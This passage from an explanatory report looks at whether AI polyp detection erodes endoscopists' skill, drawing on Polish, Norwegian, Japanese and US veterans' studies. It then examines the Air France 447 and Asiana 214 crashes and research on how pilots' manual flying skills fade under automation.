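| Norway, 7 inexperienced endoscopists (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI (odds ratio 1.43, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced ones did not. After the AI was removed, neither group's polyp detection differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues reported neither a loss nor a gain in skill.

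However, the trial was too small to exclude a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI was removed was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89, so a true odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both studies. At 0.76, the Norwegian doctors' detection rate would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. If the two outcomes are comparable, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between the odds ratios about 7 times in 100. The Norwegian odds ratio is adjusted for differences between doctors but not for changes in their patients.

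The outcome measured in Norway may also have hidden a loss of skill, because it excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small adenomas, the same problem would not have shown up in the Norwegian results. However, a loss confined to the smallest polyps would matter less to patients.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid the AI little attention, since it did not help them find more. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to it, and report that doctors found its sound signal especially disturbing. If the doctors ignored the AI's marks, they were unlikely to become dependent on them.

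The results for the inexperienced doctors are less reliable. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The group's colonoscopies after the AI also took place, on average, about 17 months later than those before it. Doctors early in their careers could have improved with practice in that time, which could have offset a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian results average all of a doctor's colonoscopies after the AI was removed, so a loss that lasted only a few weeks could easily go unnoticed.

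### Three years at a Japanese centre

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who, like the Polish ones, alternated between AI and unaided work. A single centre in Japan installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. From three years of examinations, the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed the examinations.

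Okumura and colleagues tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are drifting above or below an expected level. In rooms without the AI, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the AI was introduced kept improving, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

Three years is long enough for a slow loss of skill to appear, but doctors may also improve in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. The centre had no comparable doctors who never used AI, so we cannot tell whether its doctors would have improved more without it. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners.

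Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the study found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that the AI's marks might draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group reports 16 invasive cancers with AI and 31 without. (The reply also gives rates of 0.7 and 1.8 per cent, but 31 of 2,356 patients is 1.3 per cent.) If the two groups of patients were alike, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 25. Okumura's group thinks the patients differed in ways the matching did not capture. The cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, and a doctor should see a growth of that size with or without AI.

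That seems the more likely explanation, but it casts some doubt on the matching. If patients with more disease increasingly went to the rooms without AI over the three years, that shift could hide a decline over time, though a constant difference between the patients in the two sets of rooms would not.

### What the American veterans' study adds

The largest study of AI in routine colonoscopy, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), had a control group. It covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, which had supplied AI to randomly selected hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at 42 hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 without it, a difference of about 5 percentage points in favour of AI.

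The study measured doctors' performance with AI available. The AI could have compensated for any decline in their unaided detection, and Dominitz and colleagues say that AI's effect on skill remains undetermined.

Budzyń and colleagues also claimed that trials could exaggerate the benefit of AI. In most trials, doctors examine some patients with AI and others without it. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, their unaided results will be lower than they were before the AI arrived, and the benefit will look larger than it is. The veterans' study avoids this problem by comparing hospitals that had AI with their own earlier results and with hospitals that never received it. Its gain of about 5 points is smaller than the 8 points in the randomised trials, but a decline in unaided work cannot explain it.

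### Lost skill or less effort

A doctor who finds fewer adenomas without AI may have become less able to spot them, or she may be as able as ever but not looking as hard. Studies that report only detection rates cannot distinguish the two, although authors tend to call both deskilling.

If the Polish decline was real, reduced effort seems a better explanation than lost skill. People lose skills through disuse, but these doctors had kept searching for polyps without AI. They performed 648 such diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The data for the later period include only about 39 colonoscopies with AI per doctor, and each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their career. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and asked whether the doctors had instead changed their habits. Budzyń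 and colleagues' explanation is that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which describes effort more than ability.

Some evidence suggests that AI changes how doctors look for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, interpret this as doctors waiting for the software's marks when they should be searching for polyps. But the experimenters measured this effect while the AI was running. Nobody has shown that it persists after the AI is off, when doctors know that no marks will appear.

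Withdrawal times don't suggest that doctors hurry when they have AI. The times did not change in the veterans' hospitals, and both groups of Norwegian doctors took longer with AI than without it. But a doctor can spend ten minutes on an inspection and pay little attention, and the Polish study has no withdrawal times.

In another letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that a doctor who can count on the AI to spot polyps may concentrate instead on exposing the whole lining and judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmless as long as the doctor can still manage when the AI is missing or wrong. It could even benefit patients, but only if the doctor exposes more of the lining than before, which none of these studies measured.

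Lost skill and reduced effort should differ in how well a doctor does on a test and how quickly she recovers. A doctor who has lost skill would do worse even when trying her hardest, and would need practice to recover. If she has only been making less effort, she would do as well as ever on a test, and might recover within days of learning that she would no longer have the AI.

To tell lost skill from reduced effort, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for a year, with the AI group still working some days unaided. Before and after the year, every doctor would look for polyps in recorded videos without AI, knowing that it was a test. If the AI group did worse on its unaided days but just as well on the videos, its doctors were probably trying less hard. If it did worse on both, they had probably lost skill. The researchers would then remove the AI and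 see how quickly detection recovered.

Video tests cannot show whether a doctor has become worse at steering the camera behind folds. A second endoscopist could test this by re-examining some patients on the same day and counting the growths the first had missed. This would also reduce the problem of changing patients, because the second examination shows how many growths each patient had to find. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in a random order. Such trials could establish whether AI causes a decline, but they would need tests such as video tests and repeat examinations to explain why.

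### Safeguards for clinical skill

Doctors need to be able to work without AI because it can fail or they may move to a clinic that does not have it. They also need to spot for themselves the growths that AI is poor at detecting. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that AI did not help doctors in the veterans' hospitals find more sessile serrated lesions. These growths can also become cancerous but look quite different from ordinary adenomas.

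The most common proposal is to schedule regular work or simulator practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for all clinicians who use AI, and Levartovsky and Kopylov for trainees. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators take manual control for part of each shift. But the Polish doctors were already working without AI on alternate dates, and detection fell in those colonoscopies. Days without AI may preserve skill, but if the Polish result is real, they do not ensure that doctors use it fully.

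Van de Sande and colleagues also want clinics to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. An overall rate can hide a decline in unaided work, so this seems sensible, but an audit of one doctor would be slow. Suppose that her true detection rate falls from p₁ to p₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, a clinic needs roughly

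n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

colonoscopies before the change and as many after it. For a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, n is about 820. The Polish doctors averaged 42 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months before the AI, and at that pace it would take a doctor nearly five years to perform 820. A whole clinic, at about 200 in three months, would need a year. Clinics could therefore monitor their doctors as a group, but would need a video test or repeat examinations to identify an individual who was getting worse.

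In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing, or making people think for themselves before they accept a machine's answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, having physicians write down a diagnosis before they saw the AI's had mixed results. This would be harder to arrange in a colonoscopy, where the AI's marks appear on live video. The software could perhaps delay each mark by a second or two so that the doctor could try to spot the polyp first, but she might then learn to wait for the mark.

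None of these studies compared doctors who had a safeguard with doctors who did not. Sánchez describes audits of unassisted competence as a proposal that still needs validation. Doctors at the Polish and Japanese clinics regularly worked both with and without AI, but neither study had a comparison group that always used AI, so we cannot tell whether the unaided work protected anyone's skill.

Trainees may need different safeguards, because they could come to depend on AI before they have learned to manage without it. Calafiore reports that an editorial on the veterans' study called AI a possible crutch that could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone took it away. The little evidence on this is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later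 performed better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

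## Air France Flight 447 and the sudden return of manual control

A doctor whose AI stops working can finish the colonoscopy at her own pace, but a pilot has to fly the aircraft from the moment the autopilot disconnects. On 1 June 2009, two copilots had to take over Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, at night and near storm clouds over the Atlantic. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The sensors cleared in about a minute, but by then the pilots had stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, based its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) on the flight recordings, which searchers recovered from the seabed in 2011.

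### The last 263 seconds

The captain had left the cockpit for a rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 hours of experience, was flying, and the copilot in the left-hand seat, who had 6,547, was monitoring. The captain had put the less experienced copilot in charge but had never said so in front of both of them.

An A330 measures its speed with three pitot probes, heated tubes that face the oncoming air. Computers calculate the speed by comparing the pressure inside each tube with that of the surrounding air. Near a storm, ice crystals can enter a probe faster than the heater can melt them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and the displayed speed falls even though the aircraft has not slowed down. Such blockages usually clear in a minute or two.

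| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The flight controls change to a mode with less protection, and the copilot on the right takes over. The automatic control of engine thrust disconnects soon afterwards. |
| 5 and 8 | The stall warning sounds twice, for less than a second each time. |
| 11 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds. The flying pilot is raising the nose, which reaches 11 degrees. |
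| 31 | The left-hand speed display recovers after 29 seconds. The aircraft has slowed by about 50 knots and is climbing. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The flying pilot selects take-off thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 60 | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet, 3,000 above its cruising height. |
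| 97 | The captain returns. |
| 100 | The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 130 | The flying pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning restarts. |
| 252 | An automatic voice warns that the aircraft is sinking towards the surface. |
| 263 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. |

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, which loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330 showed its pilots the angle of the nose above the horizon but not the angle of attack, and the two can differ. At the end of Flight 447, the nose was only about 16 degrees up, but the aircraft was falling so fast that the air met the wings at more than 35 degrees.

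The sidestick on an A330 sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to rules called a control law. Under normal law, the computers keep the angle of attack below the point at which the wing stalls, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the measured airspeeds became inconsistent on Flight 447, the computers switched to alternate law, which in this case did not include this protection.

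The pilot flying pulled back on the stick, which made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lose speed. In the BEA's simulation of about the first 50 seconds, an aircraft with nobody touching the controls gradually rolled left but stayed close to its original height.

### Why the handover failed

The pilots were still paying attention. They had been discussing the weather and adjusting the radar, and two minutes earlier they had turned 12 degrees to the left to avoid a storm. The BEA found no sign of drowsiness in the recording. But the autopilot had been correcting for turbulence, so neither pilot had any recent feel for the controls. They had to act before they had time to get used to flying the aircraft, a problem that had worried Bainbridge.

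The pilots did not know why the autopilot had disconnected. Within two seconds the aircraft rolled more than 8 degrees to the right, and the flying pilot corrected with large movements of the stick. The startle effect, an abrupt response to an unexpected event, can explain much of this reaction. The false speed readings also affected the altitude reading, because the computers use speed to correct the air pressure from which they calculate height. The altitude on his display dropped by about 330 feet, and he may have pulled up to regain height that the aircraft had hardly lost.

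The BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick. Controlling the roll may have taken all his attention, or he may have been following an earlier plan, since he had repeatedly talked about climbing above the cloud.

The two pilots never agreed on what the aircraft was doing. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop climbing. On an A330, neither pilot can easily see how the other is moving his sidestick. The monitoring pilot seems to have assumed that the correction was working and gone back to look for the fault. He then switched the source of his colleague's speed display, probably to help him, but the old source was about to recover and the new one was still wrong. When the captain returned, they told him they had lost control and tried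 everything. He had not seen the climb that caused the stall, and the stall warning stopped within seconds of his arrival.

The copilots' training had not prepared them for this. Each had practised flying with unreliable speed readings in a simulator in the previous six months, but without the fault messages they faced over the Atlantic. They had practised approaches to a stall at low altitude, when they expected the stall warning and knew what to do. At cruising height, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the warning, and airline pilots almost never flew by hand there. Their difficulty was therefore partly that they had never learned a skill they needed, which is different from the loss of learned skills that researchers have measured in other pilots.

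The flight director probably made things worse. It draws two bars on each pilot's main display to show how to steer, and when the airspeed readings became unreliable, the bars disappeared. They came back automatically whenever two of the readings agreed, which made them look trustworthy. But they no longer guided the pilot to his cruising height, and for 49 of the 54 seconds of continuous stall warning, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute.

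Neither pilot mentioned the new setting. The BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed the flight director bars because he believed they would keep him at his cruising altitude. If so, he made a commission error because of mode confusion. The nose stayed close to the angle the bars indicated, which suggests that he followed them but does not establish what he was looking at. The procedure for unreliable airspeed readings requires pilots to switch the flight directors off.

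### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a cricket-like chirp, and a red light that also comes on for many other emergencies. The warning starts when the angle of attack passes a threshold, which is lower at high speed. Because the probes had iced over, all three measured speeds were so low for a few seconds that the computers raised the threshold to about 10 degrees. This cut short an early warning that should have lasted several seconds.

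Angle-of-attack sensors are unreliable in weak airflow, so the designers made the computers reject their readings when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This switched off the stall warning, which prevented false alarms and must have seemed safe, since an airliner should never fly that slowly.

Flight 447 was falling with its nose up, so little air flowed straight into the speed probes, and the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. The computers then rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped, although the angle was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was far deeper in the stall than when the warning had started. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the computers accepted the angle readings again and the warning restarted, and pulling the nose up could stop it. The BEA counted ten restarts, and on at least two occasions the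 pilot responded by pulling up and the warning stopped.

A pilot who judged his actions by the stall warning would have learned to do the opposite of what was needed. This does not explain how the stall began, because the warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds before it stopped. The BEA also doubted that the crew could still have recovered at that point. Keeping the warning on would have helped the captain most, since it was the clearest clue to the stall and it stopped just as he returned to the cockpit.

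### Whether the crew ignored the warning

When the stall warning sounded, neither pilot mentioned a stall, and the flying pilot kept the nose up. The recording does not establish that they ignored the warning, since they may not have taken in the sound, or they may have heard it and not believed it.

*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes researchers' three main explanations for missed alarms. One is that frequent false alarms lead pilots to distrust the real ones. Another is that harsh sounds raise pilots' stress and make them want to stop the noise before working out what it means. The third is inattentional deafness, in which a demanding task uses up the attention pilots need to notice a sound at all.

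The laboratory evidence for inattentional deafness is mixed. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people reported a brief tone during an easy visual task, but only 7 did during a hard one. Murphy and colleagues then failed to find the effect in four experiments. Studies in flight simulators and real flight give it more support. *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* cites several that attributed missed alarms to limited mental resources. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* adds that a brain response called the P300 is weaker when people miss a sound, so researchers need not rely only on what people say they heard.

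Flight 447's pilots had a heavy load. A tone warning that the plane had left its selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. But missing a brief tone in a laboratory is quite different from missing a voice that repeats "stall" for 54 seconds. Inattentional deafness could more easily explain a failure to notice the first two stall warnings, which lasted less than a second each, although the monitoring pilot did ask "What is that?", possibly about one of them.

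The flying pilot's actions suggest that he heard the long warning, at least at first. He selected take-off thrust, which was part of the usual response to an approaching stall at low altitude, and later asked whether he had done so. But 51 seconds into the warning, he said he had the impression of going fast, and he cut the thrust. He may have mistaken the shaking of the stalled wings for a sign of excessive speed. He may also have believed that an A330 could not stall, which is true under normal law.

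It seems more likely that the pilots heard the stall warning and did not believe it than that they stopped hearing it as their workload grew, though the second explanation cannot be ruled out. Airline pilots hardly ever hear a stall warning, so this was not the kind of alert fatigue found in hospitals, and the crew had little experience of judging when to believe the warning. According to the BEA, almost all the crews who heard it in earlier cases of iced probes found it surprising and irrelevant.

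### How cockpits rank their alerts

Aviation rules divide cockpit alerts into three classes by urgency. A warning, shown in red, requires the crew to act immediately. A caution, usually amber, requires them to notice immediately and act later. An advisory informs the crew and may require action later. On the A330, the loss of the autopilot triggers a red message and a sound like a cavalry charge, while the loss of automatic thrust triggers an amber message. A central screen, the ECAM, shows up to seven lines of messages, most important first, with an arrow if there are more.

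Airliners also hold back many less urgent alerts during take-off and landing. An alert about a minor fault that can wait until the aircraft has climbed away might lead a pilot to abandon the take-off when it is safer to continue. Ranking and delaying alerts keeps the red ones fairly rare and distinct, unlike the pop-ups at UCSF.

Flight 447's computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the ECAM's ranked list showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. No message identified the speed readings as the cause, so nothing on the screen directed the pilots to the right procedure. The order changed quickly as new messages arrived, and the monitoring pilot read them out haphazardly while the aircraft climbed. One line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have strengthened the fear of flying too fast.

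The altitude alarm also drowned out more important information. After it had sounded continuously for about 27 seconds, one of the pilots pressed a lit amber button. The BEA thinks he may have been trying to silence the alarm, but the button for that was the unlit one beside it. Suppressing alerts by phase of flight did not help, because cruise is normally the quiet phase. The 60-knot rule was also meant to suppress alerts, and it suppressed a true one because its designers had not allowed for an airliner this deep in a stall.

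### Pilot error, design or training

The BEA's specialists asked whether another crew would probably have done the same. They compared the accident with 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from deliberate descents. But none of the crews appears to have followed the procedure for unreliable speeds or switched off the flight directors. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and five crews descended after hearing it.

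Much of what Flight 447's pilots did was therefore ordinary, but unlike the other crews, they climbed steeply and kept the nose up. Pilot error, which Airbus emphasised in its defence, explains this difference. It does not explain why so many other crews also failed to use the procedure, and replacing these two pilots would not have fixed that problem. In another incident, in 2003, both pilots of an A330 pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed the nose down firmly when the stall warning sounded.

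The design of the cockpit explains the missing diagnosis, the misleading bars and the warning that stopped. It may also explain why the monitoring pilot did not see his colleague pulling back. But crews in older cockpits made the same mistake. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 with iced probes received warnings of both excessive speed and a stall. They took the stall warning, a shaking control column, for a sign of flying too fast, and slowed down until the aircraft stalled. In 1996 the crew of a Birgenair Boeing 757 with a blocked probe also failed to recognise a shaking column as a stall warning. A warning that pilots can feel might have helped on Flight 447, but these crashes show that such warnings do not always work.

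Lack of training helps to explain why two qualified copilots did not recognise a stall at high altitude. It does less to explain why this crew crashed when the 13 other crews did not, since they had probably had much the same training. Together, the cases suggest that design and training gave crews little protection against a bad first reaction, and that Flight 447's pilots reacted worst. The BEA also found fault with the design and training, and with the pilots' response.

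French courts have disagreed about how much the companies were to blame. In 2023 a court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. An appeal court convicted both in May 2026, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the first court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that the case against Air France was that it failed to train crews for iced probes, and the case against Airbus was that it failed to warn airlines urgently enough. Both companies said they would appeal. The companies can be legally responsible even if different pilots would have saved the aircraft.

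### New sensors, procedures and training

An AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. Within months of the crash, European regulators ordered airlines to replace it on A330s and A340s. Later certification rules in Europe and the United States required new probe designs to cope with ice crystals. Better probes are the most direct remedy, because a crew whose speed readings stay correct does not face the emergency.

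Manufacturers rewrote the stall procedure in 2010 so that pilots lower the nose first, then add thrust as needed. The old procedure emphasised thrust more, and for a stall warning just after take-off it called for a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees. The BEA suggests that the pilot at the controls may have remembered this figure and used it at an altitude where it could not work.

Regulators then required upset-recovery training, in which pilots practise recovering an aircraft that has unintentionally stalled or tipped too far. The American rule, issued in 2013, gave airlines until 2019 to add full stalls to their simulator sessions. It was also a response to the Colgan Air crash of February 2009, in which a captain pulled back on the controls when his stall warning activated. Simulator training cannot easily startle pilots, because they expect something to go wrong. Instructors can make a fault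 more surprising by not announcing it or by varying its timing.

Recommendations alone may not change much. After the 1974 crash, American investigators wanted pilots to rely on the angle of the nose when their speed readings failed. Investigators of stall accidents in 2004 and 2005 called for training in high-altitude stalls. Flight 447's captain had practised one in a simulator when he qualified on another Airbus in 1990, but neither copilot had.

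Similar accidents continued after 2009. In July 2014 an MD-83 flying for Air Algérie stalled at high altitude in icing conditions, killing 116 people. That December an AirAsia Airbus A320 crashed into the Java Sea after its autopilot disconnected, its controls changed to alternate law and the copilot pulled the aircraft into a stall. Both crashes came before the American training deadline, and neither involved the A330's old probes, so they provide little evidence of whether the later measures work.

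The absence of another A330 crash like Flight 447 is also weak evidence that the training works. Such crashes were rare even with the old probes, since at least 14 other crews had lost their speed readings and landed safely. If the new probes ice up less often, there will be fewer crashes even if pilots handle the emergency no better than before. To test the training, investigators could repeat the BEA's comparison with crews who have lost their speed readings since it began, and check how many held a steady height, switched off the flight directors and followed the procedure.

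## Asiana Flight 214 and pilots' manual flying skill

Unlike Flight 447's pilots, who knew that they had to fly the aircraft themselves, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 thought that an automatic system was still controlling their speed when it was not. On the clear morning of 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco too low and too slow and hit a seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. In *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) mainly blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their poor monitoring of the speed, and found that Boeing's manuals and the airline's training also contributed. The board wanted Asiana's pilots to fly by hand more often, but the studies of pilots' skills suggest that they lose other skills as well as hand flying.

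### How the autothrottle stopped holding the speed

An autothrottle moves the levers that control engine thrust. In speed mode, it adds power whenever the aircraft's speed drops below the speed the pilots selected. In some other modes, the autopilot controls the speed by raising or lowering the nose.

A captain training on the 777 was flying, an instructor beside him was monitoring, and a third pilot was observing from a seat behind them. The crew let the aircraft drift above the normal descent path, and 5 nautical miles from the runway it was about 400 feet too high. The trainee had to lose height and speed at the same time. He had already set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height they would climb to if they abandoned the landing.

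At about 1,550 feet, he tried to descend faster by selecting "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the autopilot. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle added power to climb. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.

If a pilot overrides the thrust levers in flight level change, the autothrottle switches to a mode called HOLD and leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. Roger Cox, who investigated the crash for the NTSB, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that Boeing wanted pilots to be able to adjust the thrust without switching the autothrottle off. The word HOLD appeared on the pilots' displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.

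Albright, in *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, reproduces the NTSB's timeline, from which these times come:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 84 | The trainee selects flight level change at 172 knots. |
| 77 | The thrust levers reach idle, and the autothrottle changes to HOLD. |
| 35 | The aircraft passes 500 feet at 137 knots, its target speed, but it is descending too fast and the engines are still at idle. |
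| 30 | The instructor says that they are on the glide path. |
| 19 | At 219 feet and 122 knots, four red lights beside the runway show that the aircraft is much too low. |
| 11 | A low-speed alert sounds at 124 feet and 114 knots. |
| 7 | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward. |
| 4 | The control column shakes to warn of a stall. |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the seawall at 106 knots. |

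At 500 feet the plane was briefly at the correct speed of 137 knots, but it was still slowing down. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon the landing because the descent was too steep and the thrust too low. They continued, as crews do in about 97 per cent of unstable approaches, according to industry figures in the NTSB's report.

The instructor recalled seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. Flight recorder data match the speed he remembered and place that moment about 18 seconds before impact. He moved the thrust levers 11 seconds later. Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the ground if he had done so when the alert sounded.

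The crew also came close to restoring automatic speed control by accident. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching off both flight directors and then switching the monitoring pilot's back on. With the autopilot off, having both flight directors off at once would have returned the autothrottle to speed mode, but the instructor left his on.

### What the pilots believed

The trainee's error was mode confusion. He expected the flight level change mode to make the aircraft descend when it was set to climb, and then expected the autothrottle to hold a speed it was no longer controlling. He told investigators he thought the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and would take over again if a pilot moved the levers and let go. He also expected it to add full power if the aircraft became dangerously slow, as a protection on his previous aircraft, the Airbus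 A320, would have done.

The 777 does have a similar feature, which can switch the autothrottle on when the speed falls too low. On this approach, that meant below 124 knots, but HOLD blocks the feature. According to ABC7 News' *NTSB releases final report on Asiana Airlines crash*, an NTSB investigator said that if the autothrottle had re-engaged, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the crash.

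Other pilots misunderstood the system too. When investigators described the same sequence of actions to Asiana instructors, two correctly predicted HOLD, one expected the thrust levers to advance again, and another did not know. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's 777 pilots since 2006 learned only in 2012 that HOLD removed the low-speed protection. FlightGlobal reported similar confusion among other 777 and 787 pilots.

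The trainee had been in a class where an instructor warned about the problem. Cox reports that the instructor had encountered it several times on real approaches, but nobody added his warning to the airline's manuals. The simulator exercise on the automatic switch-on feature showed it working but never showed HOLD blocking it. The trainee might have remembered a demonstration of this longer than a remark in class.

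Mode confusion explains why nobody expected the speed to fall, but not fully why three pilots failed to see it falling on the displays in front of them. Cox counts 28 seconds between the speed first dropping below 137 knots and the instructor pushing the levers forward. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, since the pilots were busy with a rushed descent and speed was the one thing they thought the automation was controlling. As on Flight 447, however, nobody recorded where the pilots were looking.

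### Little practice in visual approaches

On most airline approaches, a radio beam called the glideslope shows pilots whether they are too high or too low. The glideslope at San Francisco was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent from the view outside and from their height and distance. The NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, note that this was the trainee's first such approach in a 777 outside a simulator. He had 9,684 hours of flying experience, but Lacagnina's *Mismanaged Descent* (2014) reports that he had made only eight flights in the 777 with instructors, all ending in approaches guided by a radio beam. The instructor was supervising a trainee for the first time.

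The trainee told investigators that he was "very concerned" about the approach, according to Claims Journal's *Asiana Crash Pilot Set Throttles He Didn’t Understand to Idle* (2013). He thought he could not refuse it because other pilots were accepting visual approaches.

Much of the trouble began before the trainee selected the wrong mode, because the aircraft was already too high. A normal descent loses about 300 feet per nautical mile, so at 6.3 miles the aircraft should have been about 1,900 feet above the runway. It was at about 2,600 feet, and the trainee reduced his rate of descent. In a simulator, test pilots who started from the aircraft's position at 5 miles could not achieve a stable approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. When they started at the right height, they managed it every time.

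The NTSB argued in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) that more hand flying in training would most likely have led the trainee to notice the falling speed and add power. It would also have improved his use of trim. Trim takes the load off the control column at a given speed, so a pilot can feel the speed change. But hand flying alone would not have taught him what the autothrottle's HOLD mode does. He also lacked practice in working out whether he was too high, which a pilot can do with the autopilot on.

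It is also unclear how much skill the trainee had lost and how much he had never acquired. Asiana hired him with no flying experience, and he had flown its airliners since the 1990s. Two former Asiana pilots told investigators that most of the airline's crews were uncomfortable flying manually, but neither their account nor his record shows how well he had once flown visual approaches.

### Which skills fade

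Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 American airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator without the usual automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. In one test, they flew an automatically planned route by hand, without an autopilot or flight director. In another, they navigated using older radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out what comes next. The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that normally identifies instrument faults, then made instruments fail.

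| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| **Hand flying during arrival** | |
| Strayed off course | 1 of 48 assignments |
| More than 10 knots from the assigned speed | 7 of 48 assignments |
| More than 300 feet from the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 assignments |
| **Navigation** | |
| Failed to set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Misjudged the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
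| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 pilots |
| **Instrument faults** | |
| Strayed from the altitude because of a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Strayed from the heading because of a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Slowed to the stall warning because of false airspeeds | 15 of 16 pilots |

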